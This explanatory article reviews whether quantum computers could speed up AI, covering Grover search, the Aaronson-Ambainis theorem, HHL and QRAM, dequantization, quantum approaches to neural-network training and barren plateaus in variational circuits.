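Grover's algorithm suits problems where a short calculation generates and tests each candidate solution. It is particularly poorly suited to searching a stored database, the use that popular accounts often describe, because the quantum computer has to read in the entries before it can compare them. Hoefler and colleagues estimate that it would read them 10,000 times more slowly than a classical chip.

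### Have better gates changed the estimates?

Quantum engineers have since found ways to run the resource-intensive gates more efficiently. *Magic state cultivation* (2024) describes a much more efficient way to prepare the special states that these gates consume, although it warns that the effect on whole algorithms is hard to predict. *The Fast for the Curious* (McArdle, Dalzell and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a logical gate takes about 27 microseconds, roughly a sixth of the 2020 figure for a Toffoli gate.

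Since the crossover time scales with the square of the gate time, this makes it nearly 40 times shorter. Against a million classical processors, the minimal check would break even after about 7 years instead of 280, and simulated annealing after about 23,000 years instead of 880,000. If Toffoli gates became 100 times as fast as in 2020, these times would fall to 10 days and 88 years. Quadratic speedups might then be useful for some unusually simple checks, so the 2020 numbers may not be a permanent limit.

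Researchers in the field still expect little from quadratic speedups. *Quantum algorithm for credit valuation adjustments* (2021) studies a calculation that banks use to price the risk of default. Its conclusions were somewhat less pessimistic than those of Babbush and colleagues because of better circuits, but it still found that early fault-tolerant machines were unlikely to benefit from such speedups. *Quantum-Accelerated Self-Consistent Field* (2026) gives a similar warning about a chemistry method based on Grover's algorithm. In *The Grand Challenge of Quantum Applications* (Babbush, King and colleagues, 2025), Google's quantum team writes that a practical advantage within the next two decades probably requires speedups greater than quadratic.

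### AI systems rarely search blindly

Grover's algorithm is quadratically faster than checking candidates at random, but successful AI systems don't search at random. In chess, a classical method called alpha–beta pruning skips lines of play that can't affect the choice of move. If it considers the best moves first, it examines only about the square root of the number of possible lines, the same saving that Grover's algorithm offers.

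Training is a more extreme case. A small neural network with a million 8-bit weights has 2^8,000,000 possible settings, and Grover's algorithm would need about 2^4,000,000 queries to find the best one. Developers instead use gradient descent, which calculates how a slight change to each weight would affect the error, then adjusts all the weights to reduce it. This often finds good weights within thousands or millions of steps, though not necessarily the best ones.

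Quantum search can also work on top of such methods. Amplitude amplification, a generalization of Grover's algorithm, starts with the candidates that a clever method would propose. If the method succeeds with probability p, amplitude amplification finds an answer in about 1/√p quantum runs, compared with about 1/p classical runs. An AI model that wrote a correct program once in a million attempts would need about 800 quantum runs.

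However, the quantum computer would have to run the whole AI model in superposition. A language model with a billion weights, tiny by current standards, performs about a billion multiplications for each word or word fragment it writes. The machine Hoefler and colleagues imagine performs 10,500 multiplications per second, so each word or fragment would take about 26 hours, even if the machine had enough qubits. By their formula, a quantum search using this model would have to run for about 160 million years before it became faster than a search on a single classical chip.

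### The Aaronson–Ambainis theorem

A larger speedup would avoid most of this overhead, but the known exponential speedups rely on special structure in the input. Shor's algorithm, for example, factors numbers by finding the period of a repeating sequence, and a random sequence almost never repeats in this way. *The Need for Structure in Quantum Speedups* (Aaronson and Ambainis, 2009) conjectures a property of polynomials. If the conjecture is true, quantum computers can't answer yes-or-no questions about most random inputs with exponentially fewer queries than classical computers.

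The connection with polynomials comes from an earlier result. If a quantum algorithm reads its input with T queries, its probability of answering "yes" is a polynomial in the input bits, of degree at most 2T. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives a small example of such a polynomial with four bits:

f = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

The influence of a bit is the average squared change in f when that bit flips. It is 0.25 for x₄, 0.02 for x₁ and x₂, and 0.01 for x₃. A classical computer predicting f should therefore read x₄ first. If x₄ is 1, f must lie between 0.6 and 0.9. The computer can then read the most influential remaining bit, and continue until the unread bits barely affect f.

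This method fails if a polynomial depends only slightly on each of a vast number of bits. Aaronson and Ambainis conjectured that this can't happen when the degree is low and the polynomial's value varies appreciably. Previous proofs guaranteed only that some bit has an influence above a bound that shrinks exponentially as the degree grows. Aaronson recounts in *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)* that Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein announced a full proof in 2019 but withdrew it after another mathematician found a flaw.

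An AI system proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture in 2026. David Turturean of the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) ran a research system based on a non-public Anthropic model. The system had a complete proof on the third day, and the proof checker Lean accepted it. Blanc and colleagues then worked through the argument and wrote an explanation for experts. *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework* (2026) gives another proof.

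Turturean (2026), in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture*, shows that some bit always has an influence of at least (v/d)⁷, where d is the degree and v is the variance of the polynomial over random inputs. The total number of bits doesn't matter. It follows that a classical algorithm can estimate the quantum algorithm's probability of answering "yes" to within ε, for all but a fraction δ of inputs, with at most

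(4T)⁸ / (ε¹⁴ δ⁸)

queries. This grows polynomially with T, so it rules out an exponential advantage. But the polynomial is enormous. For ten quantum queries and ε = δ = 0.1, the formula allows the classical algorithm more than 10³⁴ queries. The true requirement may be far lower, but the theorem doesn't exclude the quartic speedups that Babbush and colleagues found promising. It also counts only queries, and the classical algorithm may need a very long time to work out which bit to read next.

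### Where exponential speedups remain possible

Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, writes that the proof excludes one type of speedup, which most specialists already doubted. He was responding to some commentators who had greeted it as the end of quantum advantage. The proof doesn't affect Shor's algorithm, whose input is periodic rather than random, or the simulation of molecules and materials, which generally doesn't use oracle queries.

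The restriction to yes-or-no questions matters too. In 2022, Takashi Yamakawa and Mark Zhandry found a search problem based on a random function for which a quantum computer needs exponentially fewer queries than a classical one. A solution is a string that belongs to a particular error-correcting code and passes tests set by the random function. The code gives the problem structure that the random function lacks. Bennett's limit on Grover search still holds, because it applies when candidates have no useful structure.

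The theorem therefore has little direct bearing on AI, because chess positions, computer programs and training data are far from random, and AI works because it exploits their regularities. But the theorem does undermine the hope that quantum computers would give an exponential speedup on yes-or-no questions regardless of their structure. Anyone who predicts such a speedup for AI needs to name a regularity that only a quantum algorithm can exploit.

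Matthew Hastings found a quartic speedup for tensor principal component analysis, a task fairly close to machine learning that involves finding a hidden pattern in a noisy, many-dimensional table of numbers. But Google's team notes that most algorithms with speedups greater than quadratic have strict requirements that commercially interesting problems rarely meet. Quantum linear algebra, the basis of many proposals for faster machine learning, also has this difficulty.

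### Quantum versions of an ideal agent

The broadest search in AI theory covers every possible program. In 2000, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI, an idealized agent that considers all the computable environments it might be in. It chooses the policy π, a rule for selecting actions, that does best on a weighted average:

π* = argmax_π Σ_ν 2^(−K(ν)) V_ν(π)

Here K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates environment ν, and V_ν(π) is the expected total reward of policy π in that environment. Simpler environments get more weight, and the agent updates the weights as it makes observations. No computer, classical or quantum, can run AIXI exactly, because no program can calculate K for every environment.

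Computable approximations of AIXI are extremely slow. In 2020, Elliot Catt and Hutter tried to speed up an approximation of AIXI's prediction method using ideas from Grover's algorithm and quantum counting, which estimates what fraction of candidates pass a check. They found that the probabilities are often so small that the error exceeds the result unless the computer runs very many trials.

Even a program of only about 12 characters takes up roughly 100 bits, which gives it a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Detecting it takes around 2¹⁰⁰ random trials on a classical computer and around 2⁵⁰ on a quantum one. At 10 milliseconds per trial, the quantum computer would need about 360,000 years.

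Perrier and Bennett describe a simple model of an agent whose memory is a quantum state, rather than trying to speed up a classical agent. They compare it with AIXI, which plans by copying its history into temporary memory and exploring different futures from there. The quantum agent can't copy an unknown quantum state, and measuring a quantum environment changes it. Perrier and Bennett mention Grover's algorithm as a possible source of speedups, but they don't establish a speedup for the agent as a whole.

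*Hamiltonian Formalism for Comparing Quantum and Classical Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) describes quantum and classical agents with Hamiltonians, mathematical objects that determine how a physical system changes over time. Each function, such as learning, reasoning or recursion, has its own Hamiltonian. In the Hamiltonian for reasoning, every violated logical rule adds energy, so the lowest-energy states are the logically consistent ones. The order of operations can matter for a quantum agent in ways that it doesn't for a classical agent, and a quantum agent can disturb a piece of evidence by learning from it.

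Perrier presents this as a language for comparing agents, but doesn't prove that the quantum agent would earn more reward or find good actions sooner. The disturbance also arises only when the evidence is quantum. An agent that learns from text, images or program output can copy its evidence freely.

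## Quantum linear algebra: recommendation systems and neural-network training

Neural networks spend most of their running time multiplying large tables of numbers called matrices. A quantum computer that handled matrices exponentially faster could therefore help AI far more than quantum search could. *Quantum algorithm for linear systems of equations* (Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd, 2008) introduced an algorithm, known as HHL, that seemed to make this possible. Many later proposals for exponentially faster machine learning extend HHL or use it as a subroutine.

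### How HHL solves equations

A system of linear equations has the form Ax = b, where A is a matrix with N rows and N columns, b is a list of N known numbers and x is a list of N unknowns. Many machine-learning methods reduce to solving such a system. A classical computer needs at least N steps just to write down the answer. The HHL algorithm instead represents each list by the amplitudes of a quantum state, so a billion numbers take only 30 qubits.

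The algorithm relies on eigenvectors, which are lists that A only stretches or shrinks. The stretching factor is called the eigenvalue. To solve the equations, it is enough to split b into eigenvectors and divide each part by its eigenvalue. Take these two equations:

0.75x₁ + 0.25x₂ = 1

0.25x₁ + 0.75x₂ = 0

The eigenvectors are (0.707, 0.707), with eigenvalue 1, and (0.707, −0.707), with eigenvalue 0.5. HHL then takes four steps:

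1. It loads b into a qubit with amplitudes 1 and 0. This state is an equal mixture of the two eigenvectors.
2. It applies operations built from A, which rotate each eigenvector's complex amplitude at a speed set by its eigenvalue. Phase estimation, a procedure that Shor's algorithm also uses, records these speeds in extra qubits without destroying the superposition.
3. It gives one more qubit an amplitude for 1 that is inversely proportional to the eigenvalue, here 0.5 for the first eigenvector and 1 for the second.
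4. It undoes the phase estimation and measures that last qubit. If the result is 1, which happens 62.5% of the time, the division has worked. Otherwise it starts again.

The original qubit ends up with amplitudes 0.949 and −0.316, which are in the same proportion as the solution, x₁ = 1.5 and x₂ = −0.5. But measuring the qubit gives only 0 or 1, with probabilities of 90% and 10%. A single run reveals neither x₁ nor x₂, and even many runs of this measurement don't show that x₂ is negative. Other measurements can estimate a feature of the whole solution, such as how closely it resembles another list of numbers.

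The number of steps grows roughly as

HHL: log(N) s² κ² / ε

classical: N s √κ log(1/ε)

where s is the largest number of nonzero entries in any row, κ is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, and ε is the error allowed. The classical formula is for the conjugate gradient method, a standard solver, when all eigenvalues are positive. The ratio κ is called the condition number. If it is large, the quantum computer has to estimate some eigenvalues very precisely, and the final measurement usually fails.

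HHL scales exponentially better than classical methods in N but worse in κ and ε. *Quantum algorithm for systems of linear equations with exponentially improved dependence* (Childs, Kothari and Somma, 2015) removed much of the disadvantage in ε with an algorithm that prepares the solution state in a time that grows only polynomially with log(1/ε).

The advantage in N is probably real for some matrices. Harrow and colleagues showed how to rewrite any quantum computation as a sparse system of equations, one in which most entries of the matrix are zero. A classical algorithm that solved all such systems as fast as HHL could therefore simulate any quantum computer efficiently, and hardly any specialist expects such an algorithm to exist. But this result doesn't show that the systems that arise in machine learning are hard for classical algorithms.

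### Aaronson's four conditions

In *Quantum Machine Learning Algorithms* (2015), Aaronson explains that HHL keeps its exponential speedup only under four conditions:

- The quantum computer can load b quickly. If loading takes a number of steps proportional to N, or to any fixed power of N, the speedup disappears before the calculation starts.
- It can quickly apply the operations built from A. This is possible if A is sparse and the computer can find the nonzero entries in each row without searching.
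- The condition number doesn't grow like a power of N.
- The user needs only a summary of x. Learning a particular entry generally takes about N runs.

Physics problems sometimes meet all four conditions. In 2013, David Clader and colleagues applied HHL to the scattering of electromagnetic waves by an object with a regular shape. The matrix is sparse, a simple formula gives its entries, and engineers want only one number, a measure of how strongly the object scatters the waves. But Clader and colleagues couldn't rule out a classical algorithm that would do this restricted task nearly as fast.

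The first condition is harder to meet in machine learning, because no simple formula generates photographs or sentences. The last is often hard to meet too, because developers usually want all of a network's weights so that they can copy the network and run it on ordinary chips.

### What quantum memory would cost

Most proposals for quantum machine learning load their data from a quantum random access memory (QRAM). An ordinary memory chip takes an address and returns the number stored there. A QRAM would take a superposition of addresses and return a superposition of the numbers stored at them, as if it had looked up all of them at once.

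The exponential saving applies to the time for each lookup, not to the size of the memory. A QRAM still needs a separate place for each of N numbers, and a typical design connects them with a branching tree of about N switches. Each lookup passes through only about log N levels of the tree, or about 40 for a trillion numbers. Writing the numbers into the memory takes about N steps, but the user has to do this only once.

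Every switch has to preserve superpositions, so errors are a serious problem. If each switch needed its own logical qubit, a memory for a trillion numbers would need about a trillion logical qubits. Aaronson adds that if each stored number had its own active processing element, the comparison with classical computers would be unfair, because a classical computer with that many parallel processors could solve the equations in about (log N)² steps. The QRAM therefore has to be passive, like an ordinary memory chip, which conflicts with error correction because error correction constantly measures and repairs qubits.

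A quantum computer can do without a QRAM by going through the stored numbers one after another, but then each lookup takes about N steps. At the 27 microseconds per logical gate that McArdle and colleagues estimated, a single lookup among a trillion numbers would take about ten months. (Some newer algorithms avoid the problem by processing data as a stream.)

### The recommendation system that lost its exponential speedup

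For two years, the best candidate for an exponential speedup on a practical learning task was the algorithm in Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash's *Quantum Recommendation Systems* (2016). An online store with m users and n products wants to suggest something a particular user will like. It knows only some of the users' preferences, but it assumes that tastes are mixtures of a small number k of patterns, which means the full table of preferences is close to a matrix of rank k.

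The quantum algorithm loads the user's known preferences as a quantum state and uses phase estimation to separate the strong patterns in the table from the weak ones. It keeps the part of the state that fits the strong patterns and measures it to get one product. Products with higher predicted scores are more likely to come up. The store needs only one good suggestion, so readout isn't a problem.

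The quantum algorithm's running time grows polynomially with k and with the logarithm of mn. For 100 million users and a million products, that logarithm is about 47. The running time of the best classical algorithms then available grew polynomially with m and n themselves. In *Quantum Computing in the NISQ era and beyond* (2018), the physicist John Preskill called this a significant speedup for a real-world application, but warned that nobody had a convincing argument that classical computers couldn't match it.

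Aaronson had asked Ewin Tang, an undergraduate at the University of Texas at Austin, to prove that no fast classical algorithm existed. Tang tried for a year and then discovered one, according to Aaronson's *Customers who liked this quantum recommendation engine might also like its dequantization* (2018). Aaronson was skeptical at first. He arranged for Tang, then 18, to present the result to experts, including Kerenidis and Prakash. The experts found no error in four hours of lectures and questions.

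*A quantum-inspired classical algorithm for recommendation systems* (Tang, 2018) uses the same data structure that Kerenidis and Prakash designed for loading quantum states. The structure is a tree. If one user's scores for four products are 0.4, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.2, the tree stores their squares at the bottom (0.16, 0.16, 0.64 and 0.04), the sums of neighboring pairs above them (0.32 and 0.68), and the total, 1, at the top. A quantum computer can use these sums to prepare a state whose amplitudes are the four scores.

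A classical computer can use the same tree to pick a product at random. It starts at the top and goes left with probability 0.32 or right with probability 0.68, then chooses in the same way at the next level. It picks the third product 64% of the time, as often as a measurement of the quantum state would.

This sort of sampling tends to find one large entry hidden among a million small ones almost at once, while a computer that can only look up entries may need a million tries. Sampling also makes it easy to estimate how well two lists x and y match. If the squares in x add up to 1, the computer picks entry i with probability xᵢ², calculates yᵢ/xᵢ, and averages the results. Reducing the error to ε takes about 1/ε² samples, however long the lists are.

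Tang's algorithm samples some rows and columns, finds the strong patterns in this much smaller table, and estimates how well the user's preferences match each one. It then samples a product from the resulting combination of patterns. The number of rows and columns it samples depends on the number of patterns and the required accuracy, but not on the number of users or products. It is only polynomially slower than the quantum algorithm.

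A polynomial gap can still be large. Tang's bound on the running time grows roughly as k¹²/ε¹², where k is the number of patterns and ε is the error. With ten patterns and an error of 0.1, this factor alone is 10²⁴, though Tang suspected that the true exponents were much smaller. Both algorithms also assume that the store already knows a constant fraction of all preferences, which real stores don't. Tang's algorithm was therefore not a practical new tool for online stores, but it removed the main evidence for an exponential quantum speedup in machine learning.

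### What dequantization leaves standing

Researchers call this kind of result dequantization. *A brief history of quantum vs classical computational advantage* (2024) attributes the original exponential advantage to assumptions about the input. Tang proposed a fairer comparison, in which the classical algorithm may sample from the data quickly if the quantum algorithm is assumed to load it quickly.

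Aaronson had noticed a similar case in 2015. A quantum algorithm for sorting data points into two groups took a number of steps proportional to 1/ε, but random sampling could do the same job in 1/ε² steps if the data were uniform enough to load easily. From late 2018 onward, researchers dequantized algorithms for principal component analysis, which finds the main patterns in a dataset, and for low-rank linear equations. They then extended the method into a general framework covering most quantum algorithms for matrices.

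The remaining quantum advantage can be large. *The Quartic Gap Between Quantum and Dequantized Algorithms for Linear Algebra* (Chakrabarti, Herman and colleagues, 2026) measures the difficulty of a matrix by a number ρ, whose square is roughly the number of equally strong patterns in the matrix. With the condition number and error fixed, quantum algorithms need about ρ queries to the data, and the best dequantized algorithms need about ρ⁴. The paper proves that no classical algorithm with sampling access can do substantially better in the worst case. OpenAI's model GPT-6.1 Sol discovered the main result.

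Babbush and colleagues considered quartic speedups promising for early fault-tolerant machines. But the comparison leaves out the time needed to build the data structure. In the hard cases, the matrix has about ρ² rows and ρ² columns, so a classical computer can simply read all ρ⁴ entries. Writing them into a QRAM takes about as long. If ρ is 1,000, the quantum computer needs only about a thousand queries, but someone first has to store about a trillion numbers. The quantum computer is faster overall only if the user solves many problems with the same stored matrix.

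Dequantization works for matrices with few strong patterns. A sparse matrix can have as many strong patterns as it has rows, in which case sampling takes more computation as the matrix grows. HHL was designed for sparse matrices, so it keeps its exponential advantage on them. According to Chakrabarti and colleagues, Allan Grønlund and Kasper Green Larsen have proved an exponential advantage in the number of queries for some sparse systems whose condition number grows only logarithmically.

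The Fourier transform, which rewrites a list as a sum of waves, also helps some quantum algorithms keep their advantage over classical ones. Each entry of the transformed list depends on every entry of the original, so samples from the original list give little information about the transformed one. Aaronson and Ambainis showed that comparing one random list of n numbers with the Fourier transform of another takes a classical computer at least about √n/log n steps, while a quantum computer needs only about log n if it can load both lists quickly.

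An exponential speedup for AI would therefore need a learning task with a suitable matrix, data that are easy to load and a short answer. Some researchers think training neural networks can be turned into such a task.

### Turning training into one system of equations

*The Holy Grail of Quantum Artificial Intelligence* (Gabor, Sünkel and colleagues, 2020) suggested that replacing all the steps of gradient descent with one quantum algorithm might be the largest gain AI could get from quantum computing. *Towards provably efficient quantum algorithms for large-scale machine-learning models* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed a way to do this with a variant of HHL.

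HHL solves only linear equations, in which no unknown is squared or multiplied by another, but a network's weights affect its errors in nonlinear ways. Liu and colleagues deal with this by treating products of weights as additional unknowns, a method called Carleman linearization. Consider a network with a single weight u, and suppose that each training step changes it to

0.9u − 0.05u²

Starting from 1, the weight u becomes 0.85 and then 0.729. We can treat u² as a separate unknown, v. The exact rule for updating v involves u³ and u⁴, but dropping those terms leaves the rule that v becomes 0.81v. The rules for u and v are now both linear. Starting with u and v at 1, two steps give u = 0.725, close to the correct 0.729.

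Each step now gives linear equations that connect the new values to the previous ones. Together, the equations for all the steps form one large system whose solution contains the entire history of the training run. A network with a million weights has 10¹⁸ products of three weights, so a run of 100 steps has about 10²⁰ unknowns, whose values can be stored as the amplitudes of a 67-qubit state.

Liu and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, the running time grows linearly with the number of steps T and only polynomially with the logarithm of the number of weights. Under somewhat weaker conditions, it grows as T². The network has to be sparse, so that few weights are nonzero and each update depends on few others. The steps must also be small and the training dissipative, meaning that errors shrink from one step to the next, as in the example when u is multiplied by 0.9.

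They tested these conditions with classical experiments on ResNets, a type of image-recognition network. They trained a network with 7 million weights, kept the largest 10%, and tracked an estimate of the linearization error as training continued. The estimate fell at first but then grew exponentially, so they suggest reading out the weights and reloading them every 100 steps. This lowered the network's accuracy each time, but ten steps of classical training after each readout helped it recover. For a larger network with 103 million weights, they checked the conditions only immediately after removing 90% of the weights.

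The error estimate also ignored the many directions in which changing the weights barely affects the network's performance. Errors in those directions don't shrink, so the experiments provide only partial evidence that training is dissipative enough.

Liu and colleagues argue that nobody is likely to dequantize their algorithm, because a classical method that solved every dissipative nonlinear system this fast could simulate any quantum computer. This is the same argument as for HHL, and it has the same gap, since the hardest dissipative nonlinear systems may be very different from neural networks.

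### From a thousand weights to 10²¹

Liu and colleagues analyzed how the running time grows, not how long training would take. Wolf, Sakhnenko and colleagues (2026), in *A Realistic End-to-End Runtime Crossover Estimation for Quantum-Enhanced Training*, estimated the time for 100 training steps, using products of up to three weights. In their main calculation, only 100 weights are nonzero, however large the network is. They made three comparisons, each of which includes more of the work:

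| Quantum costs included | Classical rival | Weights at crossover | Time at crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving the equations | Classical solver for the same equations | 10³ | 10⁹ seconds (30 years) |
| Also loading and readout | Classical solver for the same equations | 10⁶ | 10¹⁹ seconds (300 billion years) |
| Also computing the gradient | Ordinary gradient descent | 10²¹ | Over 10²⁰ seconds (3 trillion years) |

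(For the last row, the paper gives both 10²⁰ and 10²¹ weights.)

The crossover at a thousand weights is less encouraging than it looks, because the quantum method is compared with a very weak classical one. The classical method has to solve a system with about a hundred billion unknowns, which exists only because the quantum method needs linear equations. By Wolf and colleagues' formula, ordinary gradient descent would complete the same 100 steps in about three minutes, even on the slow classical computer they assume.

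The time jumps to 10¹⁹ seconds because of readout. Each measurement destroys the quantum state, so the computer has to solve the equations again before the next one. Finding which 100 weights are nonzero takes only about 460 runs. But measuring their values to within 0.01 takes about 10 billion, because the number of runs in the method Liu and colleagues chose is proportional to the cube of the number of weights.

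The last comparison removes even the theoretical advantage for very large networks. The equations describe how the network's error depends on its weights. Wolf and colleagues assume that a classical computer calculates the numbers in these equations by computing the gradient, as each step of gradient descent also requires. This takes time proportional to the number of weights.

Over 100 steps, gradient descent computes 100 gradients, while the quantum method computes one and uses equations in place of the other 99. So even if the quantum part took no time, training would be at most about 100 times faster, however large the network. The speedup could be exponential only if a compact formula could generate the numbers when the quantum computer needed them, and neural networks trained on ordinary data generally have no such formula.

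The limit of 100 weights is also very restrictive. The quantum running time grows with the fifth power of the number of nonzero weights. The quantum algorithm keeps its scaling advantage only if this number grows more slowly than the fifth root of the network's size, which is about 250 for a network with a trillion weights. If the network keeps 10% of its weights, as in Liu and colleagues' experiments, Wolf and colleagues find no crossover once they include readout.

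### Do the assumptions favor the quantum computer?

Estimates this extreme depend heavily on their assumptions, and many of Wolf and colleagues' assumptions favor the quantum computer. They assume a classical computer that performs a billion operations per second, while a single modern AI chip can perform about a million times as many. They also assume that the quantum computer performs each of its most resource-intensive gates in 10 nanoseconds, and they don't count the resources needed to produce the magic states that these gates consume. McArdle and colleagues estimate 27 microseconds per logical gate, which is 2,700 times as long.

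Wolf and colleagues also count almost no computation for looking up entries of the matrix. They count only measurements that land on the final training step, although most of the quantum state describes earlier steps. The equations need second and higher derivatives, but their estimate includes only the computation of the gradient. They also assume that training is fully dissipative, which they call an unnatural requirement for typical networks. The quantum computer returns just 100 weights, while gradient descent returns all of them.

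Other assumptions put the quantum computer at a disadvantage. Wolf and colleagues use an older equation solver, whose number of steps grows as κ²/ε², because it was the only one with a detailed published estimate for error-corrected hardware. Newer solvers scale as κ log(1/ε). For the values Wolf and colleagues use, κ = 202 and ε = 0.01, a newer solver would need about 400,000 times fewer steps if the constant factors were similar. A better readout method might need only about a million runs instead of 10 billion. Wolf and colleagues also assume that the runs happen one after another, but a million runs could be done at the same time on a million quantum computers.

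By a rough calculation, a million quantum computers using the newer solver and the better readout method to train a network with a trillion weights would need more than two years to obtain 100 nonzero weights, at 27 microseconds per gate. By Wolf and colleagues' formula, 100 steps of ordinary training for a network of this size take about 2 × 10²⁰ operations, or two days on a single modern AI chip running at full speed. The figure of 10²¹ weights shouldn't be taken literally, but the conclusion that this method is impractical doesn't depend on it.

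### Can training take n + t·log n steps?

Spiropulu and Neven are much more optimistic. They estimate that a data center needs about t·n² steps to train a network, where n is the number of training examples and t is the number of passes through them. Each pass runs n examples through a network that typically has about n weights. A quantum computer, they write, would need only about

n + t·log n

steps, consisting of n to write the examples into a QRAM and log n for each pass. With a trillion examples and a single pass, this is about 10¹² steps instead of 10²⁴. They acknowledge that large-scale QRAM is "still aspirational" and that nobody yet knows how to build a fault-tolerant one with such fast lookups.

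The estimate relies on Zlokapa, Neven and Lloyd (2021), in *A quantum algorithm for training wide and deep classical neural networks*. Their algorithm doesn't make passes through the data. It uses a mathematical shortcut for extremely wide networks, whose prediction for a new example after training is, on average,

kᵀ K⁻¹ y

Here y lists the correct answers for the n training examples, K is a matrix of the network's similarity scores for each pair of training examples, and k lists the similarity score between each training example and the new one. Calculating K⁻¹y means solving a system of n linear equations, which HHL can do in about log n steps if the conditions hold.

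The log n therefore applies to one prediction by a trained network, not to one pass of training. The algorithm outputs a single yes-or-no answer, such as whether an image shows one handwritten digit or another, and never produces the network's weights. Answering a million questions takes a million runs, each needing the QRAM. In the quantum formula, t should stand for the number of questions rather than the number of passes, so the two formulas describe different tasks.

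In a very deep network of this type, any two different examples look almost unrelated, so the matrix K is close to the identity matrix, which leaves every list unchanged. K therefore meets HHL's conditions. Zlokapa and colleagues point out that K has full rank, so dequantization methods for low-rank matrices don't apply. But equations with a nearly identity matrix are also easy for a classical computer, which weakens the case for a quantum one.

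One version of their algorithm sets every entry off the diagonal of K to zero, which leaves no equations to solve. The prediction then depends only on the sum of the training answers, each weighted by how similar its example is to the new one. A classical computer can estimate this sum by picking training examples at random and averaging. The number of examples it needs grows in the same way as the number of measurements the quantum computer needs. So at least this version, though exponentially faster than gradient descent, is not exponentially faster than the best classical method.

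Zlokapa and colleagues tested their approximations on pairs of handwritten digits, using networks a tenth as deep as their proof requires. The results provide little evidence about large language models. The formula applies to extremely wide networks, whose internal features barely change during training, whereas much of a language model's ability comes from the features it learns.

Suppose a future algorithm did train a language model with a trillion weights in log n steps, or about 40, and stored the weights in a quantum state. Reading out all the weights with an overall error of 1% would require at least about 10¹⁶ copies of the state. Producing those copies would take 4 × 10¹⁷ steps, which is far fewer than 10²⁴. But at 27 microseconds per step, a single quantum computer would need about 340,000 years. A data center with 100,000 modern AI chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second,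 could carry out 10²⁴ operations in about three hours.

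## Quantum neural networks on today's machines

The training methods based on quantum linear algebra need large fault-tolerant computers, which nobody has built yet. Since the mid-2010s, many researchers have instead tried to train small quantum circuits on existing noisy machines. They call these quantum neural networks, or variational quantum circuits, because training varies the gates until the circuit gives good answers.

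### A circuit with one weight

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum Deep Learning*, describe variational training as a loop between a quantum computer and a classical one. The data determine the angles of some gates. Other gates have adjustable angles, which act like a neural network's weights. The quantum computer runs the circuit many times and averages the measurements to get an output. A classical program called the optimizer then changes the adjustable angles to bring the output closer to the right answer, and the loop repeats.

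A single qubit is enough to show how this works. A rotation gate with angle φ gives a qubit that starts at 0 the amplitudes cos(φ/2) for 0 and sin(φ/2) for 1. Rotating first by a data value x and then by a weight θ has the same effect as rotating by x + θ. If the output f is the probability of measuring 0 minus the probability of measuring 1, then

f = cos²((x + θ)/2) − sin²((x + θ)/2) = cos(x + θ)

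To train the circuit, the optimizer needs the gradient, meaning how fast f changes with θ. The quantum computer can measure it by running the same circuit at two other angles:

∂f/∂θ = ½ [f(θ + π/2) − f(θ − π/2)]

This is the simplest case of the parameter-shift rule, and it is exact despite the large shifts because f is a cosine wave. *Barren Plateaus Beyond Observable Concentration* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule in a more general form.

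Suppose x is 0.5, θ is 1 and the right answer is −1. The output is 0.07, far too high. The two shifted circuits give −0.997 and 0.997, so the gradient is −0.997 and the optimizer should increase θ. Increasing θ by half the gradient's size, to 1.5, lowers the output to −0.42.

Training a quantum neural network requires running circuits many times. Estimating one output to within about 0.03 takes 1,000 runs, and calculating the derivative for each weight requires a separate pair of circuits with that weight shifted. A circuit with a million weights would need two billion runs for one training step. Classical neural networks use backpropagation, which calculates all million derivatives with a few times the computation needed to run the network once.

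The one-qubit circuit can also produce only a single cosine wave in x. Encoding x several times, with trainable gates in between, adds faster waves. The output is then a Fourier series with a limited number of terms, and a classical program, called a surrogate, can learn those terms from the trained circuit and replace it. The number of terms can grow exponentially with the number of input features, so Nair and Ferrie (2026), in *Local tensor-train surrogates for quantum learning models*, copy a circuit only for inputs near a chosen point. They want a surrogate because every query to a quantum model uses machine time, even after training. Their worst-case error bound still contains a factor that grows exponentially with the number of features.

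### Barren plateaus

In 2018, Jarrod McClean and colleagues found that gradients in many randomly initialized circuits become exponentially small as the number of qubits grows. They called the resulting training landscape a barren plateau because it is almost flat nearly everywhere. Formally, a circuit has a barren plateau if its gradient averages zero over random starting angles and the gradient's variance shrinks at least as fast as b⁻ⁿ, where n is the number of qubits and b is a constant greater than 1.

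A simple circuit already has this problem. Take n qubits at 0, rotate each by its own angle, and measure them all. Count an even number of 1s as +1 and an odd number as −1. The average output is

f = cos θ₁ · cos θ₂ · … · cos θₙ

The derivative with respect to θ₁ replaces cos θ₁ with −sin θ₁. For random angles, the square of each factor averages one half, so the variance of the derivative is 2⁻ⁿ. With 50 qubits, a typical derivative is about 3 × 10⁻⁸. The measurement error shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs, so it takes about 10¹⁵ runs to tell whether the derivative is positive or negative. At 10,000 runs per second, this would take more than 3,000 years for one weight.

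Classical networks can have tiny gradients too, but a classical computer calculates them directly instead of estimating them from random samples. Li and colleagues point out that gradient-free optimizers don't solve the problem, because on a plateau they are just as unlikely to find a direction that improves the output.

Noise and strong entanglement can cause plateaus, as can measuring many qubits at once. Li and colleagues show that gradients can vanish even when the output varies a lot, because the two shifted circuits in the gradient rule give nearly the same result. This happens, for example, when entangling gates carry a weight's effect to unmeasured qubits.

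Researchers have found many ways to avoid plateaus. In the example above, measuring only the first qubit is enough. The output is then cos θ₁, and the variance of its derivative is one half however many qubits there are. But the other qubits no longer affect the output, so a pocket calculator can compute it.

### If it can be trained, can it be simulated?

Cerezo, Larocca and colleagues (2023) suspected that most of the known remedies have this drawback in a less obvious form. Their argument in *Does provable absence of barren plateaus imply classical simulability?* starts with how a circuit's output measures the overlap between the input state and the measurement traced back through the gates. Both generally lie in a space whose size grows exponentially with the number of qubits. In such a large space they hardly overlap unless something aligns them, so the output barely varies and there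 is a plateau.

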